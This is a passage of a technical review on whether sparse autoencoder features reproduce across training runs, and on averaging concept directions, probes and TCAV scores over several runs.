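*Position* reported the opposite, finding TopK SAEs more consistent than standard ones in its selected settings. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) discusses this conflict without trying to resolve it. It relays Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that different numbers of dead features, which never activate, may explain part of it. A dead feature gets little or no training, so its vector will rarely match anything in another run. If matches are counted over the whole dictionary, a method that leaves many dead features will look less reproducible than one that leaves few, even if their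 working features agree equally well.

The evidence is more consistent within TopK SAEs. Allowing more active features improves reconstruction but makes features less reproducible, both in the table and in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. Lim and colleagues found the most extreme case, using SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M. The share of stable features fell from 64% with 64 active features to 56% with 128 and 3.4% with 256.

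Dead features explain part of that collapse. With 256 active features, 69% of the dictionary never activated, and only 21% activated often enough for Lim and colleagues to count it as live. Even among the live features, about 16% were stable, still far below the other two settings. Activations in this model have only 512 dimensions, so a sum of 256 dictionary vectors can rebuild them in many different ways, and the limit on active features may do little to favor one way over the others.

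### Width of the dictionary

Very small dictionaries agree well across seeds. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) used an SAE with 15 features to sort the reasoning steps of a 7-billion-parameter model. Over five seeds, an average of 93% of features matched between runs with a cosine similarity above 0.7.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained much larger SAEs on Gemini Embedding 2, a model that turns each text into a single vector. Between seeds, 91.8% of features matched at a width of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Paulo and Belrose also found that the shared fraction fell as they widened the SAE.

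The number of matched features can grow even as their share falls. In the Gemini SAEs, these percentages correspond to about 470, 3,560 and 17,900 matched features. The widest dictionary is therefore better for compiling a long list of reproducible features, provided there is some way to tell which ones they are. However, a feature picked at random is more likely to be reproducible if it comes from a narrow dictionary.

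Width also changes how much training each feature gets. The Gemini SAEs had 32 active features per text at the two smaller widths and 64 at the largest. In one pass through the 90 million training texts, an average feature would be active about 5.6 million times at width 512 but only about 180,000 times at width 32,768. Some of the drop in agreement could therefore come from undertrained features. A fair test of width would train the wider SAEs on more data.

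The results of Gerasimov and colleagues are more mixed. They trained TopK SAEs at three widths on three language models. These are the figures for the narrowest and the widest:

| Model and layer | Stable, 16,384 features | Stable, 65,536 features | Unstable, 16,384 features | Unstable, 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 8.0% | 5.1% |
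| GPT-2, layer 10 | 48.4% | 43.3% | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 42.1% | 63.4% | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 10 | 46.1% | 45.6% | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 7 | 65.3% | 58.8% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2 2B, layer 18 | 68.1% | 50.9% | 0.5% | 2.0% |

The stable share fell in seven of the nine cases, but the unstable share rose in only five. In layer 7 of Pythia-160M, nearly half of the features were unstable at the largest width, while layer 4 of the same model became much more reproducible. Small differences in the table may mean little, because the paper reports different figures for the same model, layer and width. For GPT-2 layer 7 at the smaller width, the table gives 44.7% stable and 8.0% unstable, but the paper gives 52% and 10% elsewhere.

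These figures also suggest that larger language models don't always have less reproducible features. Gemma-2 2B is more than ten times the size of GPT-2 or Pythia-160M, yet it had the lowest unstable shares at the smaller width. The 30% for Llama 3 8B may not be due to model size, because its SAEs were also twice as wide as any in the table and had to pass the stricter test.

### Length of training

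More training generally raises agreement. Lim and colleagues saved their SAEs at six points in training, from 50 million to a billion tokens. For SAEs with 64 active features, the share of stable features rose slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Excluding features that were rarely active or matched in only one of the other two runs, the stable share rose from 15% at 50 million tokens to 76% at a billion.

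Gerasimov and colleagues extended training further, from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. In their main GPT-2 setting, the unstable share fell at first, then levelled off, dropping only from about 10% at one billion tokens to about 8% at ten billion. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly. Longer training thus seems to make moderately reproducible features more reliable without eliminating those that almost never reappear.

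All these runs used the same data, so the remaining 8% can't be sampling noise. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different runs occupy similar subspaces, which suggests a form of non-identifiability.

An SAE can reconstruct activations well long before its features stabilize. When Ghosh and colleagues compared BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with their 500-million-token reference, the share of features passing the strict test was 2% after 5 million training tokens, 17% after 25 million and 29% after 50 million. To measure reconstruction, they replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checked how well the model still predicted the next token. On a scale from 0 (as bad as deleting the activations) to 1 (as good as using the original activations), the SAEs trained on 5 million tokens scored on average only 0.007 below the reference.

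So a good reconstruction score doesn't show that training has gone on long enough for the features to be reproducible. But the 29% measures how close a short run came to one particular long run, not how well different seeds agree, and the two runs probably started from the same weights.

### Penalising large weights

Jedryszek and Crook tried to make features more reproducible by adding a penalty on the squared weights of the encoder and decoder:

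$$\lambda_w\big(\|W_{\mathrm{enc}}\|_F^2+\|W_{\mathrm{dec}}\|_F^2\big).$$

They trained TopK SAEs with three seeds on the language model Pythia-70M. Every decoder vector in these SAEs has length 1, so the second term is constant and the penalty acts only on the encoder. The penalty raised the share of live features passing the strict test from under 2% to about 35%, and the share with a decoder match from under 10% to about 50%.

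With the penalty and 40 active features per token, only 1,699 of the dictionary's 16,384 features stayed live. If 35% of these were shared, that would be about 600 features, compared with at most about 330 without the penalty. So the number of shared features may have roughly doubled, while their share of the live features rose more than seventeenfold.

Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from finding a suitable dictionary size, and that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 features would learn similar features. They leave testing this to future work. The test would show whether the penalty leads an SAE to learn better features or mainly removes the ones that don't reappear.

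Their starting point is also surprisingly low. Lim and colleagues used the same layer of the same model, with half as many features, and found that 64% had decoder matches in both of the other runs. The twofold difference in width seems unlikely to explain such a gap, but training length could, given how low agreement was at 50 million tokens in Lim and colleagues' runs. If so, longer training might bring some of the same improvement without leaving most of the features dead.

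Other changes to SAE training have helped too. Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors at 1. On Gemma-2-2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 features, this raised the average best match between seeds for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) trains the features in a fixed order, so that the first few must give a good reconstruction without the rest. Agreement improved for the early features, but for later ones it was sometimes worse than with other SAEs.

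### Starting weights or data order?

Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all gave every seed the same data in the same order, so their counts isolate the effect of the starting weights. People who retrain an SAE often shuffle the data too, and may then find less agreement. Lim and colleagues warn that a shared order probably makes features easier to match. This may be because the same early examples push both runs towards the same features.

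SAEs can agree closely without seeing the training data in the same order. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) trained ordinary ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with two seeds that changed both the starting weights and the data samples, and the SAEs still learned similar features. Paulo and Belrose put the overlap in such earlier GPT-2 studies at over 90%, and point out that those SAEs were smaller than theirs and used ReLU instead of TopK.

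In the same study, the similarity of features across seeds depended strongly on the training objective. SAEs trained only to preserve the language model's final output learned quite different features with different seeds. When the objective also required them to keep later layers' activations close to their original values, the features became similar again. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, cites these results as evidence that directions can be stable under some objectives and not others.

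*SALVE* (2025) also varied both the starting weights and the shuffling, across ten autoencoders trained on a classifier's activations. Each run learned a distinct set of features, but using those features to suppress the classifier's response to particular classes gave nearly identical results across runs. Neither study can separate the effect of the starting weights from that of the shuffling, because the two changed together.

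Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 features on five different collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia-based datasets and one without them. Between 26% and 59% of the features matched from one collection to another. At most 15% of the principal components they used as a baseline matched, so the similarity of the texts alone doesn't explain the agreement between SAEs. Reordering a single collection should change the features less than replacing it does, but these results don't show how much less.

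Fel and colleagues came closest to testing the effect of batch order alone. They designed archetypal SAEs for image models, in which every dictionary entry must be a weighted average of fixed reference points, or close to one. The reference points are the centres of clusters in the activations, and the dictionary starts as a copy of them. They varied the order of the batches but started every run with the same dictionary, and reported that archetypal SAEs were more stable than ordinary ones.

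Brzozowski and Chung argue that the shared start produced this result. In their runs on Pythia-160M, two archetypal SAEs with identical starting dictionaries stayed at a distance of zero throughout training, where distance is 1 minus the average best cosine. When the starting dictionaries were random, the distance after 50 million tokens was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs with different starting points move towards each other. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine the features.

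Fel and colleagues' experiment didn't isolate the effect of order, because the encoder's starting weights also varied. Brzozowski and Chung found another problem in the published code, which doesn't subtract the average activation before computing the cluster centres. When all the centres lie far from the origin in roughly the same direction, even unrelated ones have a high cosine similarity. In their two test settings, the average cosine similarity between different centres was 0.36 and 0.30 before subtracting the mean, and close to zero afterwards.

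None of these studies changed only the data order for an ordinary SAE. An experiment could do this by training four SAEs, one for each combination of two sets of starting weights and two data orders. Pairs with the same starting weights but different orders would show the effect of order, although some of their agreement could come from the shared weights. Comparing pairs that differ only in starting weights with pairs that differ in both would show whether a shared order has inflated the published counts.

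## Why do some features fail to reappear?

Suppose that part of a network's activations lies in a plane, and that one SAE covers this plane with three features whose decoder vectors point at 0°, 120° and 240°. A second SAE covers the same plane with vectors at 60°, 180° and 300°. Feature strengths can't be negative, but each SAE can still reconstruct any point in the plane perfectly with at most two active features, by combining the vectors on either side of the point. Each vector is 60° away from the nearest vectors in the other SAE, so every best match has a cosine of 0.5, which is below the 0.7 threshold.

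Whether a feature has a match in another run depends on the number of features and the dimension of the subspace they span. If each run has four vectors evenly spaced in a plane, every vector in one run is within 45° of a vector in the other, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.71. Matches are less likely in subspaces with more dimensions. Twenty random directions in a plane almost always include a match for a given feature, but twenty in a ten-dimensional subspace include one only about 15% of the time.

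Whether a feature counts as reappearing also depends on the measure. Turning these three vectors by 60° gives their exact opposites. The score that *Position* recommends ignores signs, so it would count them as perfect matches, even though a feature and its opposite are active on opposite inputs.

### What could break the tie

A sparsity penalty can favor one of the two runs. Reconstructing the point at 0° takes one feature of strength 1 in the first SAE and two features of strength 1 in the second. A ReLU SAE is penalized for the sum of the strengths, so the first set would have a lower penalty if most inputs lay at 0°, 120° and 240°. In a TopK SAE that allows two active features, neither set has this advantage. This may be one reason why ReLU SAEs were the most reproducible type on GPT-2. If the inputs cover all angles evenly, the average penalty is the same for both sets and the tie remains.

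*Position* draws on a theorem about when a sparse dictionary is unique. The theorem requires the spark condition, under which no two different combinations of at most $k$ features add up to the same activation. If two dictionaries meet this condition and both rebuild a rich enough set of examples exactly, using at most $k$ features per example, they must contain the same features apart from order and scaling. The three vectors in the plane fail this condition at $k=2$. They sum to zero, so the first two add up to the third with a strength of $-1$, and the theorem allows negative strengths. Any SAE with three features in one plane and two or more active at a time also fails the condition.

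The theorem's set of examples has $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ members for a dictionary of $F$ features with $k$ active, which is more than $10^{360}$ for 16,384 features with 64 active. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* notes that checking the condition is NP-hard, so it is also impractical for a large dictionary. The theorem therefore helps explain why runs might agree or disagree, but it can't guarantee agreement for a real SAE.

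### Evidence for shared subspaces

Gerasimov and colleagues looked for this kind of ambiguity in their GPT-2 SAEs. They first measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable features fill, using the effective rank:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big),\qquad p_i=\frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j\sigma_j}.$$

Here the singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how far a group of decoder vectors extends along successive perpendicular directions. If the vectors extend equally along $r$ directions and not at all along the others, the effective rank is $r$. In samples of equal size, the effective rank was about 500 out of 768 for the unstable features and about 620 for the stable ones. It was about 450 for features that reappeared in at most 1% of the other runs.

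Gerasimov and colleagues found that the best directions from one run captured a second run's unstable features nearly as well as the second run's own best directions did. They also trained a classifier to recognise unstable features from their decoder vectors alone. It worked about as well on a new run as on the run it was trained on, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of roughly 0.7, compared with about 0.2 for calling every feature unstable.

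Unstable features from different runs tend to lie in shared subspaces, but these subspaces have far more than two dimensions. The overlap also doesn't prove that each run has found a different description of the same underlying features. The runs would also share a subspace if they all drew their unstable vectors at random from one distribution that favors some directions over others.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether the proposed mechanism can produce unstable features by building artificial activations from 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty pointed in unrelated directions and the other 20 lay in one plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly, while features from the plane had a reappearance rate of about 0.25. The same difference appeared with larger shared subspaces and other numbers of active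 features.

Rotation within the plane can't fully explain such a low rate. Twenty vectors spread around a plane would nearly always provide a match, so many of the learned vectors must have pointed partly out of the plane or left large parts of it uncovered. This fits the finding that the subspaces different runs learned for these features overlapped clearly more than expected by chance.

The artificial data contained enough information to find the 20 directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations for which the SAE used exactly one unstable feature, subtracted the contributions of all the other features, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own vectors were. But putting these centres into the decoder and retraining the encoder didn't improve reconstruction. The ambiguity therefore came from the SAE's way of fitting the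 data, and a different method might remove it.

Gerasimov and colleagues say their results show how instability can arise but do not prove that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

### What the unstable features do

Most unstable features respond to rare patterns in spelling or formatting. On average, they are active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable features. Typical automatic descriptions are "the substring 'Tor' at the start of words" for an unstable feature and "reflexive pronouns" for a stable one. The word "substring" appears in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features, while "phrase" appears in 4% of the unstable descriptions and 32% of the stable ones. Given only the descriptions, GPT-5 sorted 100 features into the two groups with 88% accuracy.

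Unstable features also matter less to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues switched off random sets of stable features, and sets of unstable features four times as large to offset their lower activity. Based on the average frequencies above, each unstable set had about 1.6 times as many total activations as a stable set. Even so, switching off the unstable sets barely changed the explained variance and only slightly worsened the language model's next-token predictions, while switching off the stable sets did much more damage. Stable features were also much more likely to have a close match in the next layer's SAE, which suggests that the network carries them forward.

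This low weight may help to explain the instability. If a feature contributes little to the reconstruction, moving its decoder vector costs little, and training has only a weak reason to put it in one place. Gerasimov and colleagues tested a related idea by changing the loss for a reconstruction error $e$ from $e^\top e$ to

$$e^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-\alpha}e,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the activations. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 towards 1 gives errors along low-variance directions more weight. It could reduce the share of unstable features, but the explained variance fell substantially.

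Unstable features aren't necessarily useless, though. Gerasimov and colleagues started an SAE from features that had reappeared in other runs, and further training moved some of them towards less reproducible directions. An average over ordinary text could also hide a feature's importance on a few unusual inputs.

### Curved concepts

The plane example assumes that no direction in the plane is more natural than another. This is plausible for concepts that vary continuously. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B's activations for days, ages, temperatures and colors lie along curves or curved surfaces (manifolds). When they moved an activation gradually from the centre of the "Wednesday" examples to the centre of the "Thursday" examples, the model's predictions changed smoothly.

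An SAE can cover a curve in at least two ways. A few features can be active together and act as coordinate axes for the subspace around the curve, or each feature can respond to its own stretch of it. Neither way determines a unique set of features, since the axes can rotate and the boundaries between stretches can shift. Bhalla and colleagues argue that different seeds may therefore give different but equally valid decompositions.

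In SAEs trained on Llama, reconstructing a concept took many more features than its subspace had dimensions, and the features covered overlapping parts of the concept. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a summary by Goodfire, the company that led the work, gives the example of temperature, where one feature responds to cold weather and another to extreme heat. Among the features for calendar years, some represented the last digit and became active every ten years, while others represented the decade.

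These experiments compare types of SAE rather than seeds, so they show that the necessary geometry exists but not that it causes features to disappear. Shifting the boundaries doesn't always prevent a match. If two runs each place seven features evenly around a circle centred on the origin, every feature is within 26° of one from the other run, which means a cosine of at least 0.90. Curved concepts should therefore cause failures mainly where an SAE has few features relative to the number of dimensions they must cover.

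Comparing whole groups of features could avoid the problem, but it may not be possible to identify the groups from decoder vectors. Bhalla and colleagues tested this with three features each for colors, days and temperature. Cosines between decoder vectors did not sort the features into the right groups, while statistics on which features were active together separated the groups most clearly.

### What more data can't supply

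Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about when SAE features converge. It compares an SAE trained on all the available data with one trained on a random fraction of it. As the data grow without limit, the two arrive at the same encoder and decoder directions, apart from their numbering, if four conditions hold:

1. Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity rule and loss, and aim to fit the same population of activations.
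2. The average loss on the sample approaches the average loss on the population, for all settings of the weights at once.
3. Training comes ever closer to the lowest possible loss on the sample.
4. All settings with the lowest population loss have the same features, apart from numbering, and any clearly different set of features has a clearly higher loss.

The proof first limits how far a trained SAE's population loss $R(\hat\theta)$ can be above the minimum $R^\star$:

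$$R(\hat\theta)-R^\star\le 2a+\eta.$$

Here $a$ is the largest gap between the sample loss and the population loss, and $\eta$ is the amount by which training missed the lowest sample loss. The second and third conditions make both terms shrink to zero. The fourth condition implies that an SAE with almost the lowest loss also has almost the right features. Two runs with different seeds therefore learn almost the same features, because both approach the same optimum.

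Researchers control whether the first condition holds, and more data can satisfy the second. More data may also help with the third by allowing more training steps, but a run that is stuck because one feature never activates could stay stuck however much data is used. The fourth depends on the objective and the network's activations, so no amount of data can satisfy it, just as more prompts can't single out one of several steering vectors with identical effects. The two covers of the plane violate this fourth condition.

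Near ties can also slow convergence when all four conditions hold. If moving a feature far from its best position barely raises the loss, training has to get extremely close to the minimum before the feature's position settles. Since unstable features contribute little to reconstruction, the 8% that remained after 10 billion tokens could be due to near ties as well as exact ones.

### Causes in the design of the SAE

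Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, trace part of the instability to the design of SAEs. Strengths can only be positive, so an SAE needs two features to represent a direction and its opposite. Features that are active together may overlap too much for their strengths to be unique. And an encoder that makes a single pass may be too simple to find the best strengths. Nelson and colleagues addressed these problems one after another, keeping each change when they added the next:

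| SAE | Agreement on artificial data | Agreement on Pythia-160M | Reconstruction error on Pythia-160M |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.166 |
| Negative strengths allowed | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.177 |
| Penalty on overlap added | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.179 |
| Five-step encoder added | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.148 |

Agreement is the average cosine between matched features from different seeds, ignoring signs. The artificial data used 4,096 independent random directions with positive and negative strengths. An ordinary TopK SAE of the same size couldn't represent both signs of every feature, which probably explains much of the first jump.

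On Pythia-160M, the final version had the lowest error but also the lowest agreement. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main remaining obstacle is optimisation, the third of Ghosh and colleagues' conditions. Shared subspaces are another possible explanation, because a better reconstruction wouldn't help to choose between equally good sets of directions. When Nelson and colleagues drew the artificial features from clusters instead of independently, agreement for the final version fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.93. That fits the shared-subspace explanation, although clustered features could also make optimisation harder.

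### Why features in crowded regions reappear

Lim and colleagues tested whether data from a single run could predict which features would reappear in others. They computed six statistics for each feature, including how often it was active, how strongly, and how much worse the reconstruction was without it. The best single predictor was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a feature's decoder vector and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. In a random pair of one stable and one unstable feature, the stable one had the higher crowding about 82% of the time. How often the features were active identified the stable one only 61% of the time, while all six statistics together identified it 87% of the time.

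A classifier fitted on Pythia-70M did almost as well on two larger Pythia models as classifiers fitted on those models' own features. On GPT-2, it ordered only 41% of feature pairs correctly, worse than guessing, until Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics to GPT-2's range. It then ordered 77% correctly, compared with 82% for a classifier fitted on GPT-2. A single run can therefore show which features are likely to reappear, but fitting the classifier first requires training with several seeds on some model.

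Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, that crowded features would reappear less often. They thought every run would have to find the same isolated direction, while vectors in a crowded region could rotate. The plane example suggests why this might be wrong. Its three vectors are far apart and have no match in the other run, but if the plane were full of vectors, any direction would have a close match. Lim and colleagues consider a similar explanation based on Gerasimov and colleagues' shared subspaces, in which a crowded feature passes the threshold because some vector always lies nearby, even if that vector represents something else.

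Lim and colleagues tested whether the matches were only nearby directions by comparing when the features were active, since features that are merely close in direction should often respond to different tokens. The activity of stable features and their matches had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match in the other run. Agreement was also higher in the most crowded tenth of features (0.95) than in the most isolated tenth (0.87). So most of these matches seem to be the same feature, and chance proximity doesn't explain the effect of crowding. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts to which every run devotes many features.

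The nearest neighbours within one SAE were also rarely active together, with a median correlation of at most 0.03, as we would expect if they covered different parts of a curved concept. But if each run could place the boundaries between those parts freely, matched features from different runs would overlap only partly. Their correlation of 0.95 suggests that the boundaries fall in nearly the same places, at least when runs use the same data order, as these did.

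The test covered only features that had matches, so it doesn't refute the subspace account of unstable features. The lower effective rank of unstable features is also compatible with their being isolated. Crowding depends on all neighbours, both stable and unstable, and stable features outnumber unstable ones by about five to one in the GPT-2 SAEs.

A more direct test would be to use the unstable features from one run to predict the combined contribution that a group of unstable features from another run makes to each activation. If the two runs represent the same content with different directions, the prediction should succeed even though no single feature has a match. If it fails, the runs probably captured different content from the same region of activation space.

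## Does averaging directions from several runs help?

When several runs give different directions for one concept, the simplest response is to average them. If the directions are noisy estimates of one true direction, averaging cancels much of the noise, and the mean is closer to the true direction than a typical run's estimate. But runs can split between different directions or all make the same error, and it may not be possible to tell this from the mean alone.

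### Noisy copies of one direction

Suppose that each of $s$ runs gives a vector of length 1, made up of a direction $u$ that all the runs share and some noise of its own:

$$v_i=\sqrt{\rho}\,u+\sqrt{1-\rho}\,e_i.$$

The vectors $u$ and $e_i$ also have length 1. Assume that the noise vectors are perpendicular to $u$ and to one another, which is nearly true of random vectors in a thousand dimensions. Any two runs then have a cosine of $\rho$, and each run has a cosine of $\sqrt\rho$ with $u$. The mean keeps the whole shared part, while the noise shrinks:

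$$\bar v=\sqrt\rho\,u+\frac{\sqrt{1-\rho}}{s}\sum_i e_i .$$

By Pythagoras, the length of the mean is $\sqrt{\rho+(1-\rho)/s}$. Dividing the shared part by this length gives the cosine between the mean and $u$:

$$\cos(\bar v,u)=\sqrt{\frac{s\rho}{1+(s-1)\rho}}.$$

Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had an average cosine of 0.25 with one another. In this model, each probe has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared direction. Their mean has a cosine of 0.88 with that direction and a length of 0.57. Raising the mean's cosine to 0.95 would take 28 such probes.

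Although the mean is shorter than a single run's vector, adding it during steering moves activations just as far along $u$, with less noise. Rescaling the mean to length 1 first increases that movement from 0.5 to 0.88, so the rescaled mean may seem to steer better partly because it moves activations further along $u$.

### Averaging vectors or pooling examples

For a difference of means, averaging over runs is the same as pooling the data. If the runs use separate batches of equal size, then

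$$\frac1s\sum_{j=1}^{s}\big(\mu_j^+-\mu_j^-\big)=\mu^+-\mu^-,$$

where the right side uses all the examples at once. Ten vectors from 100 pairs each average to exactly the vector from all 1,000 pairs, so the only reason to compute them separately is to see how much they vary. (The equality fails if each vector is first scaled to length 1.) Reusing examples adds nothing. Averaging the vectors from Braun's subsets, for instance, could only lead back to the 500-pair vector.

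Linear scores work in a similar way. If probe $j$ has weights $w_j$ and constant $b_j$, then

$$\frac1s\sum_j\big(w_j^\top h+b_j\big)=\bar w^\top h+\bar b,$$

so a committee of linear probes that averages its scores is just one linear probe with the mean weights. It costs no more to run than any of its members. A committee that votes is different. With scores of 10, −1 and −1, the average is positive but the vote is two to one against.

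Averaging the weights of classifiers fitted to small samples differs from fitting one classifier to all the data. Each sample has its own penalised optimum, and any systematic error from fitting to a small sample remains in the average. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024) used this kind of averaging in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that didn't. They then trained 1,000 probes per concept, each on a random 1,000 descriptions of either kind, and computed the mean and variance of every weight.

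Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, compared this method with a single logistic probe trained on all the available data, with the penalty $\lambda$ tuned on held-out examples. They used six language models and six datasets. These are the average accuracies, with the figures for two of the methods worked out from their reported results:

| Method | Average over all layers | Best layer |
|---|---|---|
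| Difference of means | 74.7% | 82.7% |
| One probe, penalty not tuned | 78.3% | 83.6% |
| Averaged probes | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| One probe, penalty tuned | 81.9% | 86.6% |

The averaged probes did slightly better than one untuned probe but clearly worse than one tuned probe. Zhao and colleagues' method uses a fixed penalty, so the comparison doesn't show whether averaging tuned probes would help. It does suggest that choosing the right penalty matters more than averaging.

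Averaging made the directions more stable. Gao and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random 20% of the examples, recomputed the vectors and measured the cosines between the results, ignoring sign. Across most layers, the averaged probes and the differences of means varied less than the tuned probe, though they were less accurate. But this is an easy test, because any two runs share about 80% of their examples. Two differences of means would have a cosine of about 0.8 even if the labels were random. The typical scores of 0.90 for the tuned probe and 0.81 for the untuned one are therefore weaker evidence of agreement than they look.

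### Averaging TCAV scores

Kim and colleagues recommended computing a TCAV score several times with different random examples and averaging the results. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how best to divide a fixed number of random examples among runs. They recommend several runs of modest size for a stable TCAV score. For a stable vector, they recommend using all the examples in one large run with the difference of means, which an earlier study found to be about 46 times faster than logistic regression.

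This is because the score counts only the signs of the sensitivities, which can stay random for borderline images however large the run. Independent runs give independent signs, so averaging $s$ scores divides the variance by $s$. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this by splitting 2,000 random examples among different numbers of runs. The more runs they used, the less the average score varied.

Splitting the examples across runs also changes what the average score measures. Suppose that all the zebra photos have the same small positive sensitivity, and that one run with 2,000 random examples estimates it with a standard error half as large as the sensitivity itself. The estimate is positive in 98% of such runs, so the score is nearly always 1. With ten runs of 200 examples each, the standard error in each run is about three times as large. Only 74% of these runs give a positive estimate, so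 the expected average score is 0.74. If the true sensitivity is zero, one large run gives 0 or 1 at random, while the ten smaller runs average 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.16. Splitting the examples therefore makes an extreme score less likely when there is no effect, but it also pulls the scores for weak effects towards 0.5. Average scores from different studies are comparable only if their runs used similar numbers of examples.

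### Two groups with the same mean

Suppose that five out of ten runs give exactly the direction $a$ and the other five give $b$, perpendicular to $a$. Of the 45 pairs of runs, 20 have a cosine of 1 and 25 have a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.44. Ten noisy copies of a single direction with $\rho=0.44$ have the same average. Some other common statistics are also identical:

| | Two groups of five | Ten noisy copies |
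|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between runs | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Length of the mean | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Cosine of each run with the mean | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Eigenvalues of the cosine matrix | 5, 5 and eight zeros | 5 and nine of 0.56 |

Only the last row differs. The cosine matrix is a ten-by-ten table of the cosines between all the runs, including each run's cosine of 1 with itself, so its eigenvalues add up to 10. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the runs' total squared length lies along one of ten perpendicular axes. For the noisy copies, one axis has the largest share and the rest is spread evenly over the other nine. For the two groups, two axes each have half of the total.

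Real groups would be noisy too. If runs in the same group had a cosine of 0.8 instead of 1, the two largest eigenvalues would both be 4.2. For noisy copies with the same average cosine, they would be 4.2 and about 0.64, so the difference would still be easy to see. Chance makes the smaller eigenvalues somewhat unequal. For the ten noisy copies in the table, random noise in 1,000 dimensions would spread them from about 0.45 to 0.67 if it were equally strong in all directions. Uneven noise would spread them further, by an amount that can be measured using runs with shuffled labels.

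Ten runs may also be too few to reveal a rare alternative. If 5% of runs find a different direction, ten runs will miss it 60% of the time.

Farquhar and colleagues' unsupervised probes show why such groups matter, since some predicted the character Alice's answers and others predicted the true topic. Averaging equal numbers of both kinds would give clear scores on most texts. On texts about companies, which Alice gets wrong, the two kinds of score would largely cancel, so the mean probe would be least certain on the texts that distinguish the two concepts.

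### Flipped signs and directions spread round a plane

Some methods find an axis but not which end of it is positive. For example, swapping "true" and "false" doesn't change the loss for Burns and colleagues' unsupervised truth probes. If ten runs find the same axis with random signs, the mean of their unit vectors typically has a length of about 0.3 and can be exactly zero.

Flipping the signs of some vectors doesn't change the eigenvalues of the cosine matrix, so they still show a single axis. One can then flip vectors where needed to match the sign of a reference run before averaging, or compute the axis that maximises $\sum_i(v_i^\top x)^2$ over unit vectors $x$, which doesn't depend on the signs. A few labelled examples can determine which end of the axis corresponds to the concept. SAE features need more care, because flipping one would change its meaning.

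Reversing vectors doesn't help when the runs are spread over a whole plane, which can happen if the data determine a plane but no direction within it. Ten evenly spaced directions cancel completely. Ten random ones have a short mean that points in an arbitrary direction, and the mean of another ten runs would point in an unrelated one. The eigenvalues for the evenly spaced directions are 5, 5 and zeros, the same as for two perpendicular groups, so only the individual cosines distinguish the two cases. The cosines are all close to 0 or 1 for two groups, but take a whole range of values for directions around a circle.

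### Errors that all the runs share

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between runs. If each run gives the true direction $t$ plus the same error $b$ and its own noise, the mean approaches $t+b$ as more runs are added. If $b$ is perpendicular to $t$ and half as long, the cosine between the mean and $t$ approaches only about 0.89, even if the cosine between runs is close to 1.

Reusing the same concept examples in every run builds an error of this kind into CAVs. For a difference of means with $n$ concept examples and $N$ fresh random examples in each of $s$ runs, the expected squared error of the average is

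$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^+}{n}+\frac{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma^-}{sN}.$$

The first term, from the concept examples, doesn't depend on $s$. If $n$ and $N$ are both 50 and the two groups are equally variable, averaging ten runs removes 45% of the squared error, and averaging more runs can remove at most half. The differences between runs reflect only the second term, so the significance test across runs in the usual TCAV procedure doesn't account for the choice of concept photos.

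The type of prompt can have the same effect, as with Braun's steering vectors. Averaging across several types could cancel some of the differences, provided that the errors they introduce aren't all in the same direction.

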